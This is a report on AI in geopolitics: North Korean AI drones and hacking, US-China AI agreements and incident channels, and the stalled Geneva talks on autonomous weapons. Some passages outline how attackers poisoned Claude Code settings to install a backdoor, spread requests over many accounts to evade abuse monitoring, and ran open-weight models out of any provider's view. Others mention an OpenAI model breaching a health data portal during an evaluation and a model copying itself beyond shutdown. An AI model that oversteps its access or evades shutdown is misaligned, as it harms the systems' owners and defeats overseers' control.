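North Korea's computing power is the hardest of the three to estimate because the government discloses so little, but its scientists do publish research. In a January 2024 article for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim reviewed papers in which they applied machine learning to a war-game simulation and to nuclear reactor safety. Some North Korean researchers had worked with colleagues in China. The papers show that the country has people who understand the methods, but such projects need far less computing power than a large language model.

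North Korean state media have been announcing AI weapons since at least March 2025. That month Kim Jong Un watched attack drones that the state news agency called AI-equipped, according to Israel National News' *Kim Jong Un oversees AI-powered suicide drone tests*. At an exhibition in October 2026, he called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology and said that high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority, according to *Kim Jong Un urges drone dominance as North Korea fires missiles, rockets* (2026).

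The published pictures do not show whether any of these drones can find a target alone. One series shows an aircraft crashing into a military vehicle and exploding, but a pilot could have steered it. Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian* (2026), another Romanian article, says that some of the small drones seemed to trail a fibre-optic cable. Like onboard AI, such a cable lets a drone operate where radio is jammed, but it does so by carrying a pilot's commands. The article also doubts that North Korea can produce advanced AI drones, because it depends on smugglers or on imports from Russia and China for electronic components. No outside investigators have examined a North Korean drone as closely as the Ukrainians examined the Molniya, so the claim that these drones use AI is unconfirmed.

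North Korea's hackers are much better documented. The state earns income by stealing cryptocurrency, and the FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Google has seen two North Korean groups, MASAN and PUKCHONG, use Gemini for cryptocurrency theft and for writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. A third group, APT45, sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

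A 2026 campaign shows how such a theft can begin. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* describes fake recruiters with AI-generated faces who approached people at cryptocurrency companies and sent them to imitation meeting websites. The sites told visitors to run a script, which let the attackers in. The attackers then changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the company's shared files. When a developer next started the assistant, it downloaded a hidden program that gave the attackers continued access. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* identifies the group as MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, which Google suspects, but has not proved, is North Korean. Changing the settings did not require a powerful model, because the attackers exploited the victims' own use of AI.

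AI has made a bigger difference to a slower kind of fraud, in which North Koreans take remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false names and send their wages to the government. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of them used its model Claude to invent a professional background, pass the technical interview and then do the work. They seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. The state used to need years to train people for these jobs, so a model that does most of the job for them could let it place many more workers.

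Google judged in February 2026 that neither state hackers nor propagandists had achieved "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape", as quoted in Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. The exploit_agent discovery came nine months later, so that judgement may already understate AI's effect on hacking in general. The published cases involving Russia, Iran and North Korea still mostly show old methods used faster and with fewer skilled people.

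### Stolen access and second-hand parts

The companies that run the best models try to identify and block hackers, but hackers have found ways around this. Some use software that opens accounts automatically, passes the checks and cancels before payment is due. Others send their requests through a relay that spreads them over many accounts, so no single account looks suspicious. The state-linked groups that Google names as using these methods are Chinese, but anyone can download the software.

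Attackers also break into companies' cloud accounts and use the models those companies pay for. In some cases in 2026, this cost the victim more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst bills reached $1 million. Underground shops resell the stolen access, which lowers one of the main barriers Google identified, the price of good models and computing power. A Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, broke into North American institutions' cloud systems, installed open-weight models there and ran them on the victims' chips, where no model company could monitor its requests.

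Hardware reaches these states through resale. Nvidia says that it does not sell Jetson modules in Russia and cannot track second-hand ones. The circuit board that carried the module in the Russian drones was stamped "Made in China", though how it got to Russia is unknown. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. A front company could also rent chips in a foreign data centre without moving any hardware across a border, but there is little public evidence that these states do this.

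America's four rivals also learn from one another. Deschide.MD's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești* describes an Nvidia Jetson module in a new version of the Shahed-136, a drone that Iran designed and Russia has modified with a camera and optical guidance. North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024, and South Korean intelligence believes they gained experience there in drone and electronic warfare.

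These exchanges involve drones, parts and battlefield experience, and do not amount to a joint AI programme. The flow of Chinese parts does not by itself show that Beijing directs it, since traders can profit from the shipments. China also has little reason to give away large numbers of AI chips that its own companies lack. But it does not need to arrange transfers of its language models, because its companies publish the weights of many of the best ones.

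### Running a model and training one

Using a published model is much easier than making one. Kimi K2.5, for example, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each, and the actual files are somewhat larger. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can just about hold the model, and two such servers can run it comfortably. Those sixteen chips, the number that the draft treaty of 2025 used as its unit, would cost about $1,150 a day at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour.

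Kimi K2.5's training run took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At the draft treaty's rate of 10^22 FLOP a week, the same sixteen chips would need at least eleven years to repeat that run and more than 120 years to repeat GPT-5's. Those figures don't include the failed experiments before the final run, and the work also requires people who know how to do it.

Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation. A common rule of thumb is that training requires six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K2.5 activates about 32 billion parameters at a time, so training it on ten million tokens of examples in which it complies with forbidden requests would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The sixteen chips could do this in roughly two minutes in theory and perhaps some hours in practice. The draft treaty's limit on further training of existing models is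 10^23 FLOP, about 50,000 times higher.

Inspectors would also struggle to find the equipment. Two servers of this kind fit in a single rack and draw roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as a fast charger for an electric car. A state would need a data centre, which is easier to spot, to run thousands of copies of the model at once. But it would not need one to write fraudulent job applications or study software flaws.

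A limit on training would still affect Russia, Iran and North Korea, though indirectly and after a delay. They depend on models that others train, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If the United States and China stopped training more capable models, these countries would soon have no better models to download. A ban on publishing weights above a certain capability would cut off their access to stronger models sooner, unless someone stole the weights. Neither measure would remove the models they already have.

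## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials also describe an oral understanding about other military decisions. The two governments have not signed a treaty on AI, and nothing they have announced requires either to stop building or training anything.

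### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans objected to China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. Neither government had to meet again, and the channel lapsed when Trump returned to office. Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on the choice of delegates, who were generalists without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. But better delegates might not have saved the channel, since a new president can drop his predecessor's talks.

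In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement covers only the decision itself, so both armed forces can still use AI to filter radar data, estimate where a missile will land or draw up the options that a president sees, and a president with six minutes to decide could simply approve the AI's first recommendation and still comply.

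The promise required little of either side. The Pentagon had already committed itself in its 2022 nuclear review to keeping a human "in the loop", and there was no public sign that China planned to automate nuclear launches. The promise still has some value, because a government that later wanted an automatic launch system would have to break a public commitment. In July 2026 Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

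### Beijing and Washington, 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a formal dialogue between their governments, according to China's foreign ministry (South China Morning Post, 2026). Asia Society noted in July that Washington had issued no parallel statement. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) proposed judging the summit by whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. An announcement of future talks by China alone did not meet that standard.

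The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under Trump. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

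Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments published lists of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. The passages on AI match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated a common text and changed the name of the subject.

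| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| **The term "super intelligence"** | The leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

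These texts commit the two governments to one more exchange of views and to a channel that has no starting date. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says the leaders also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, which does not appear among China's eight outcomes. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called during the visit for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs.

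### "Super intelligence"

Trump wants all American government documents to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". After the September talks, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply, which was polite but did not adopt the name.

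The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that SI means AI, but it could matter in an agreement that imposed duties. The usual Chinese translation, *chaoji zhineng*, has the researchers' meaning. On that reading, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover no system that exists today, and a government would have an excuse not to report an embarrassing failure. A one-sentence definition would solve the problem, but the September texts don't include one.

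Both meanings are already in use in American politics. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to ban "artificial superintelligence", while Trump promised to oppose anything that would "stifle" superintelligence. VOA quotes both in the same article. Ansari was using the word in the researchers' sense and Trump in his own, so their statements don't contradict each other as directly as they seem to.

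### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly before their three-way meeting with Putin. Global Times (2026), a Communist Party newspaper, reports that Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had made much the same proposal in Washington.

According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day. He said the agreement called for human involvement in every military decision and no AI autonomy in major actions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

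Bessent also gave a weaker version in the same interview, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If humans must take part in every military decision, a drone that picks its own lorry to attack breaks the agreement. Under the weaker version, the same drone is allowed once a general has ordered the operation. Bessent did not explain what "involved" means, which could be anything from approving each strike to switching the system on. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

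American plans fit the weaker version better. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills from June that aim to preserve human judgement and accountability in warfare have not passed. The PLA's wish to act faster than its enemies also favours the weaker version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must stay with humans.

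Trump spoke afterwards of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but did not name any. The claim that the two countries agreed on "minimum guardrails" is also unconfirmed, since no known text from either government contains the phrase. The evidence is consistent with a conversation about human control that Bessent later described in more detail than China has confirmed. Relying on those details in a crisis would be unwise.

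### What would set off a warning?

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, because it requires no restraint or inspectors, but it is unfinished. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear what the notifications would contain. The questions Triolo and Wu raised about thresholds and staffing were still open in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government had said publicly what should happen after an alert.

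The United States and the Soviet Union answered such questions for nuclear weapons in September 1971, in what is often called the accidents agreement. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Each side also had to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create such a risk. Missile launches that would go beyond a side's own territory towards the other required advance notice.

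The United States and the Soviet Union sent urgent messages over a hotline they had set up in 1963. It carried typed messages, despite its nickname, the "red telephone", so translators had an exact text to work from. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

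OpenAI's breach of the Australian health data portal shows where the 1971 rules would fall short. The breach happened in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing could reasonably have taken the intrusion for espionage. The 1971 rules still would not have required a warning, because the intrusion would hardly have created a risk of nuclear war.

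A better trigger might be any incident that the other side could mistake for a deliberate attack, even if it caused little damage. This would cover the cases that worry people most, but it would also produce many more alerts, and officials who receive a trivial alert every week may stop reading them carefully.

The governments of 1971 also owned and guarded the weapons they were reporting on. An AI channel would depend on the reports from companies that Triolo described. Companies may take days to notice a problem, and they have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

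### Believing a warning

A government that receives a warning has to decide whether it is true. If China caught American hackers in its networks, the United States could falsely claim that an AI model had escaped from a test, and China could do the same if its own hackers were caught. Such a claim would be more credible if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion and the intrusion then stopped. Technical evidence, such as the internet addresses the model had used, would also help, but it might reveal how a company's systems work. Kyle Chan suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

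The duty to make a stray weapon harmless would become a duty to shut down a stray model. OpenAI can shut down a model on its own servers, but this becomes much harder if the model has copied itself elsewhere. Neither government could recall an open-weight model that criminals had downloaded. In such cases, the sender could offer only information and perhaps help with the investigation.

### Unanswered calls

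China's record on military calls gives some reason to doubt that its officials would answer. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and for hours American officials could not reach senior Chinese officials by phone. The two countries' defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's Chinese counterpart refused his request to speak.

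This is partly because Chinese officers can say little in a crisis until the party leadership has decided its position. Beijing also tends to treat military contact as something the United States has to earn, and some Chinese experts argue that safety measures encourage American forces to keep operating close to China's coast. That argument would apply less to AI, since a warning about an escaped model would not make it easier for American ships to patrol the South China Sea.

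General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, did reach his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. A warning about one's own runaway model would resemble Milley's calls more than Austin's, because the caller would be offering reassurance. A written warning would also not need an immediate reply from someone authorized to give one. A harder case would be if Washington found a Chinese model in an American power company's network and wanted Beijing to explain.

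Some incidents could also fall under both the AI channel and a military one. According to China's list from September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If an AI-guided Chinese drone flew at an American warship by mistake, officers might use the military channel while civilian officials used the AI channel, and the two groups could give different accounts. Officials would have to decide beforehand which channel takes priority.

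### Who would answer?

Bessent leads the American side because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations he runs. The Treasury is close to the president, but Asia Society notes that it has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched. CAISI has the technical experts but little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its model evaluations. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about AI and hacking, but Beijing is unlikely to want to confide in an American spy agency.

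China has a similar problem. Its foreign ministry can speak for the country abroad, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct other ministries or the PLA. CnAISDA, the network of research bodies, does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which could make even a technical exchange awkward. A warning sent to the foreign ministry would still have to reach the internet regulator, the security ministries and perhaps the PLA before anyone could act on it.

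Asia Society thinks the easiest early subject for experts to discuss may be the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, since neither government wants that knowledge to spread. The United States already has people for part of this work, as its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in top-secret conditions since April 2024. But access is sensitive, because Chinese researchers argue that they need to use a system to judge its safety, and officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology.

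Sharing test methods would be easier than sharing models. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list this exchange. A rival can also learn from a test what to look for, so methods for measuring hacking ability may be among the last that either side shares.

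### Before the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times had interpreted the September wording as referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. If the leaders' meeting counted as the exchange, the two governments kept their promise without necessarily bringing any experts together.

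Trump expects to see Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, cites a South China Morning Post report that lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the subjects for the meeting. Several suspensions under the trade truce, including China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, expire on 10 January 2027. Both governments have kept adding restrictions. Washington tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing announced export controls on certain robots at the end of November. Bessent handles both trade and AI, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily delay the incident channel.

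## Why have talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have no treaty, because the talks require consensus and several leading military powers, above all Russia and the United States, don't want binding rules. At the latest conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, delegates agreed to spend two more years developing a text that may or may not be binding.

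### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules are in five protocols, on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Iran and North Korea never joined, so they cannot adopt or block its decisions.

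As Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) explains, a single country can block a proposal that every other party accepts. One advantage of this rule is that any protocol that passes has the consent of the countries whose armies it is supposed to restrain. For example, the United States, Russia and China all joined the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has grown since 2018, when only 26 of the 88 participating countries wanted a complete ban, according to the Russian news site Meduza (2018). Russia was willing to accept a French and German proposal for a political declaration on the role of humans, but that failed too. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the CCW. Most CCW parties therefore wanted a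 treaty, but the consensus rule requires more than a majority.

That month a group of government experts finished three years of work on the elements of a possible agreement. They agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, and on the need for control and human judgement to comply with the law of war. Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts, and the final report no longer mentions the design and development of these weapons, or whether they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. A duty to ensure predictability could have required an army to find out, before using a drone trained to recognise military lorries, how often it mistakes a school bus for one.

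### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and immediately stalled. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, taking part in the debate. Russia had given its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate complained that observers make "accusatory, politicized statements against States Parties" and argued that the rules give them no automatic right to speak, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript of the opening session. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own drones in Ukraine. The two explanations could both be true, since observers had an obvious reason to accuse Russia over those drones.

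The dispute pushed much of the week's work behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate changed:

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
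| Saturday, around 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, partly confirmed this account. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, quotes him as saying that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Thöni did not name the delegations.

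The change of verb is a less serious obstacle than the words "by consensus" and the instrument's undecided legal status. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty. Anews, another Turkish outlet, reports that the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Any party can object again at that point.

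### Did the United States block the treaty too?

Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate filibustering and said the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

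The Americans proposed their own plan, a five-year mandate leading to a non-binding agreement, according to Moise (2026), *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva*, a Romanian article based on Reuters reporting. If Russia had given way on Saturday morning, the conference would probably have agreed to "negotiate" something. It would not have been a binding treaty, because that goal had dropped out of the text before Russia's last objections.

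### The five states' positions

The clearest statements of position come from the September meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript. Russia said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that humans should control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how, and it argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. Russia wants the expert group to continue as a place for discussion, and in October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called it the best forum for the subject. Russia wants no new rules, and its veto in the group lets it block them.

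The United States also starts from existing law, but it asked for five years of work on how that law applies, with more meetings each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Some of the questions it raised are difficult. For example, lawyers normally review a new weapon before an army uses it, but it is unclear how large a software update must be to require another review. The request for more meetings is reasonable, because the expert group has had only ten days of formal meetings a year. The five years are harder to justify. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate one within 15 months.

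The dispute about existing law is partly about who decides how much uncertainty about a weapon's effects is acceptable. The law of war already requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Russia and the United States can reply that a commander who cannot judge the likely effects must not launch it. Supporters of a treaty, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), want that principle turned into specific bans on weapons with unpredictable effects and on weapons that target people. Without such bans, each army decides for itself.

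In September, China supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in The Straits Times, calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Iran and North Korea could observe the CCW's decisions but not take part in them, so their UN votes are a better guide to their positions. In October 2026, North Korea voted against a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and Iran abstained. North Korea also boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo a week before the conference. The Guardian later counted Iran and China among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, which Iran would not have to join.

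### What would China ban?

China said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not their development. But it defined these weapons so narrowly that its proposal was not clearly more ambitious than the American position. A Chinese paper from the same year gave them five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn and extend their own abilities beyond what humans expect. In 2022 China used the same five features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, as distinct from acceptable ones.

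On the natural reading of China's definition, the ban applies only to weapons with all five features. Few generals would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be switched off, so the ban would barely restrict the PLA. Russia's Molniya drone had no remote control, so nobody could call it back after launch. China's definition would still exclude it, because nothing suggests that it taught itself new abilities in flight.

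China joined the September consensus on a description of autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft version "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it. The consensus was real progress, but it does not settle which autonomous weapons a state would have to give up.

### Where did the Europeans stand?

Press reports disagree about whether Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian version of the Guardian's report, lists all three among the countries that opposed one and preferred a non-binding agreement, though it also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Reuters, as Moise relays it, reported that the three supported negotiations without deciding in advance whether the result should be binding.

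The September transcript fits the Reuters version better. France said the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations", but that France would work towards anything that won consensus. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" and did not mention its legal status. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for negotiations. None of the three opposed or insisted on binding law in that meeting. They may have changed their positions in private in November, but the public record does not show it.

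European states had no single position. Austria, Belgium and Ireland went much further than some others, joining Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing immediate negotiations on a treaty.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how few states are opposed. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In the committee vote that November, 164 states voted in favour and five against. The United States supported the resolution, Russia opposed it, and China, Iran and North Korea abstained. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a second resolution by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

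In 2025 the United States switched from supporting to opposing the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. It voted against again in October 2026, together with Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Israel. China and Iran were among nine states that abstained, and 163 voted in favour.

The resolutions also became more demanding, which may explain part of the change in the American position. The 2024 resolution arranged a meeting in New York. The 2025 draft, from the UN General Assembly, asked the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 resolution called for the negotiations themselves. A government could support a meeting and oppose a treaty without contradicting itself. But Trump had replaced Biden by the time of the 2025 vote, and we can't tell from the voting record alone how much each change mattered.

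In late 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote is consistent with the narrower promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, because the resolution dealt with command, control and communications as a whole.

Non-binding commitments have also been losing support. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding list of principles. Britain, France and Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. Because the list was not a treaty,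 a dislike of treaties does not easily explain the American refusal.

### The same drone, with or without a human

Even states that wanted a ban would have trouble verifying compliance. A treaty might allow a quadcopter to attack only after a soldier has approved the target on a screen, but one that attacks without approval could look identical and differ only in a single software setting. Satellites cannot detect that difference, and counting drones would not reveal it. Inspectors could read the code, but soldiers could load a different version the next day. Armies would also be reluctant to show the code to a rival, because it would reveal how to fool the drone.

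A drone's hardware gives some clues about whether it chooses its own targets. A drone with neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable cannot receive orders in flight, but it may be flying to fixed coordinates. An army could also hide autonomy by leaving the radio in place.

Wreckage sometimes provides better evidence, as it did with the Molniya, but an army that expected its drones to be examined could encrypt their computers. The examiners will also usually be from the other side in the war, so neutral governments may not believe them.

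In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep sealed records of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. Each army would give an international body a digital fingerprint of every record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A state accused of using an autonomous weapon could then open the record to prove that a person had made the decision. The scheme would do much less to catch a state that cheated, because that state could keep some drones outside the system and deny owning them.

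Poor verification only partly explains the lack of a treaty. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but armies could do without such lasers, so a state would have gained little by cheating. A state that gave up jam-resistant drones could lose battles if its enemy cheated, so it has a much stronger reason to ask for proof that others are complying.

### A treaty without the major powers

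Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Another group of states agreed to ban cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urged states to begin negotiations in 2026, and Anews reports that the coalition named the Assembly as a possible forum if the CCW failed.

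The United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have stayed out of all three treaties. Singapore said in September that a binding agreement without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa wants a treaty but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen the divisions.

The landmine treaty still achieved a good deal. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The ban on cluster munitions also had some effect in countries that didn't join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, said in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because of the political climate. But war has weakened both treaties. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Five of Russia's neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania,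 Finland and Poland, left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably achieve less. A government can blow up its landmines in front of witnesses, but it cannot prove in the same way that it has deleted a program. Many of the 163 states that voted for negotiations also have few autonomous weapons to give up. Their signatures could still matter, because a treaty that barred members from buying fully autonomous drones would shrink the export market for them. Poland and the Baltic states would be among the hardest to persuade. They have just decided that they need landmines against Russia, and they would have similar reasons to keep drones that work despite Russian jamming.

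## Does rivalry make restraint irrational?

Restraint can be rational even between rivals. It depends on how much a state could gain by racing while the other holds back, and whether the other would notice in time to respond. Two governments that distrust each other can both be better off holding back if a lead in AI fades within months. But if the first state to build superintelligence could permanently dominate the others, neither could safely hold back without being nearly certain what the other was doing.

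### The security dilemma

A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how this can happen even when every state would be content to keep things as they are. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. British ministers often overlooked this threat to Germany, though they clearly saw the threat the German fleet posed to Britain.

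AI raises the same problem. A model that finds flaws in software can help Americans repair their own networks or break into Chinese ones, and officials in Beijing cannot tell from outside which use Washington intends. Promises offer only limited reassurance, because no authority can enforce them between states and no government can bind its successors. The AI talks that Biden's officials began in Geneva lapsed when Trump returned to office.

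### Two games

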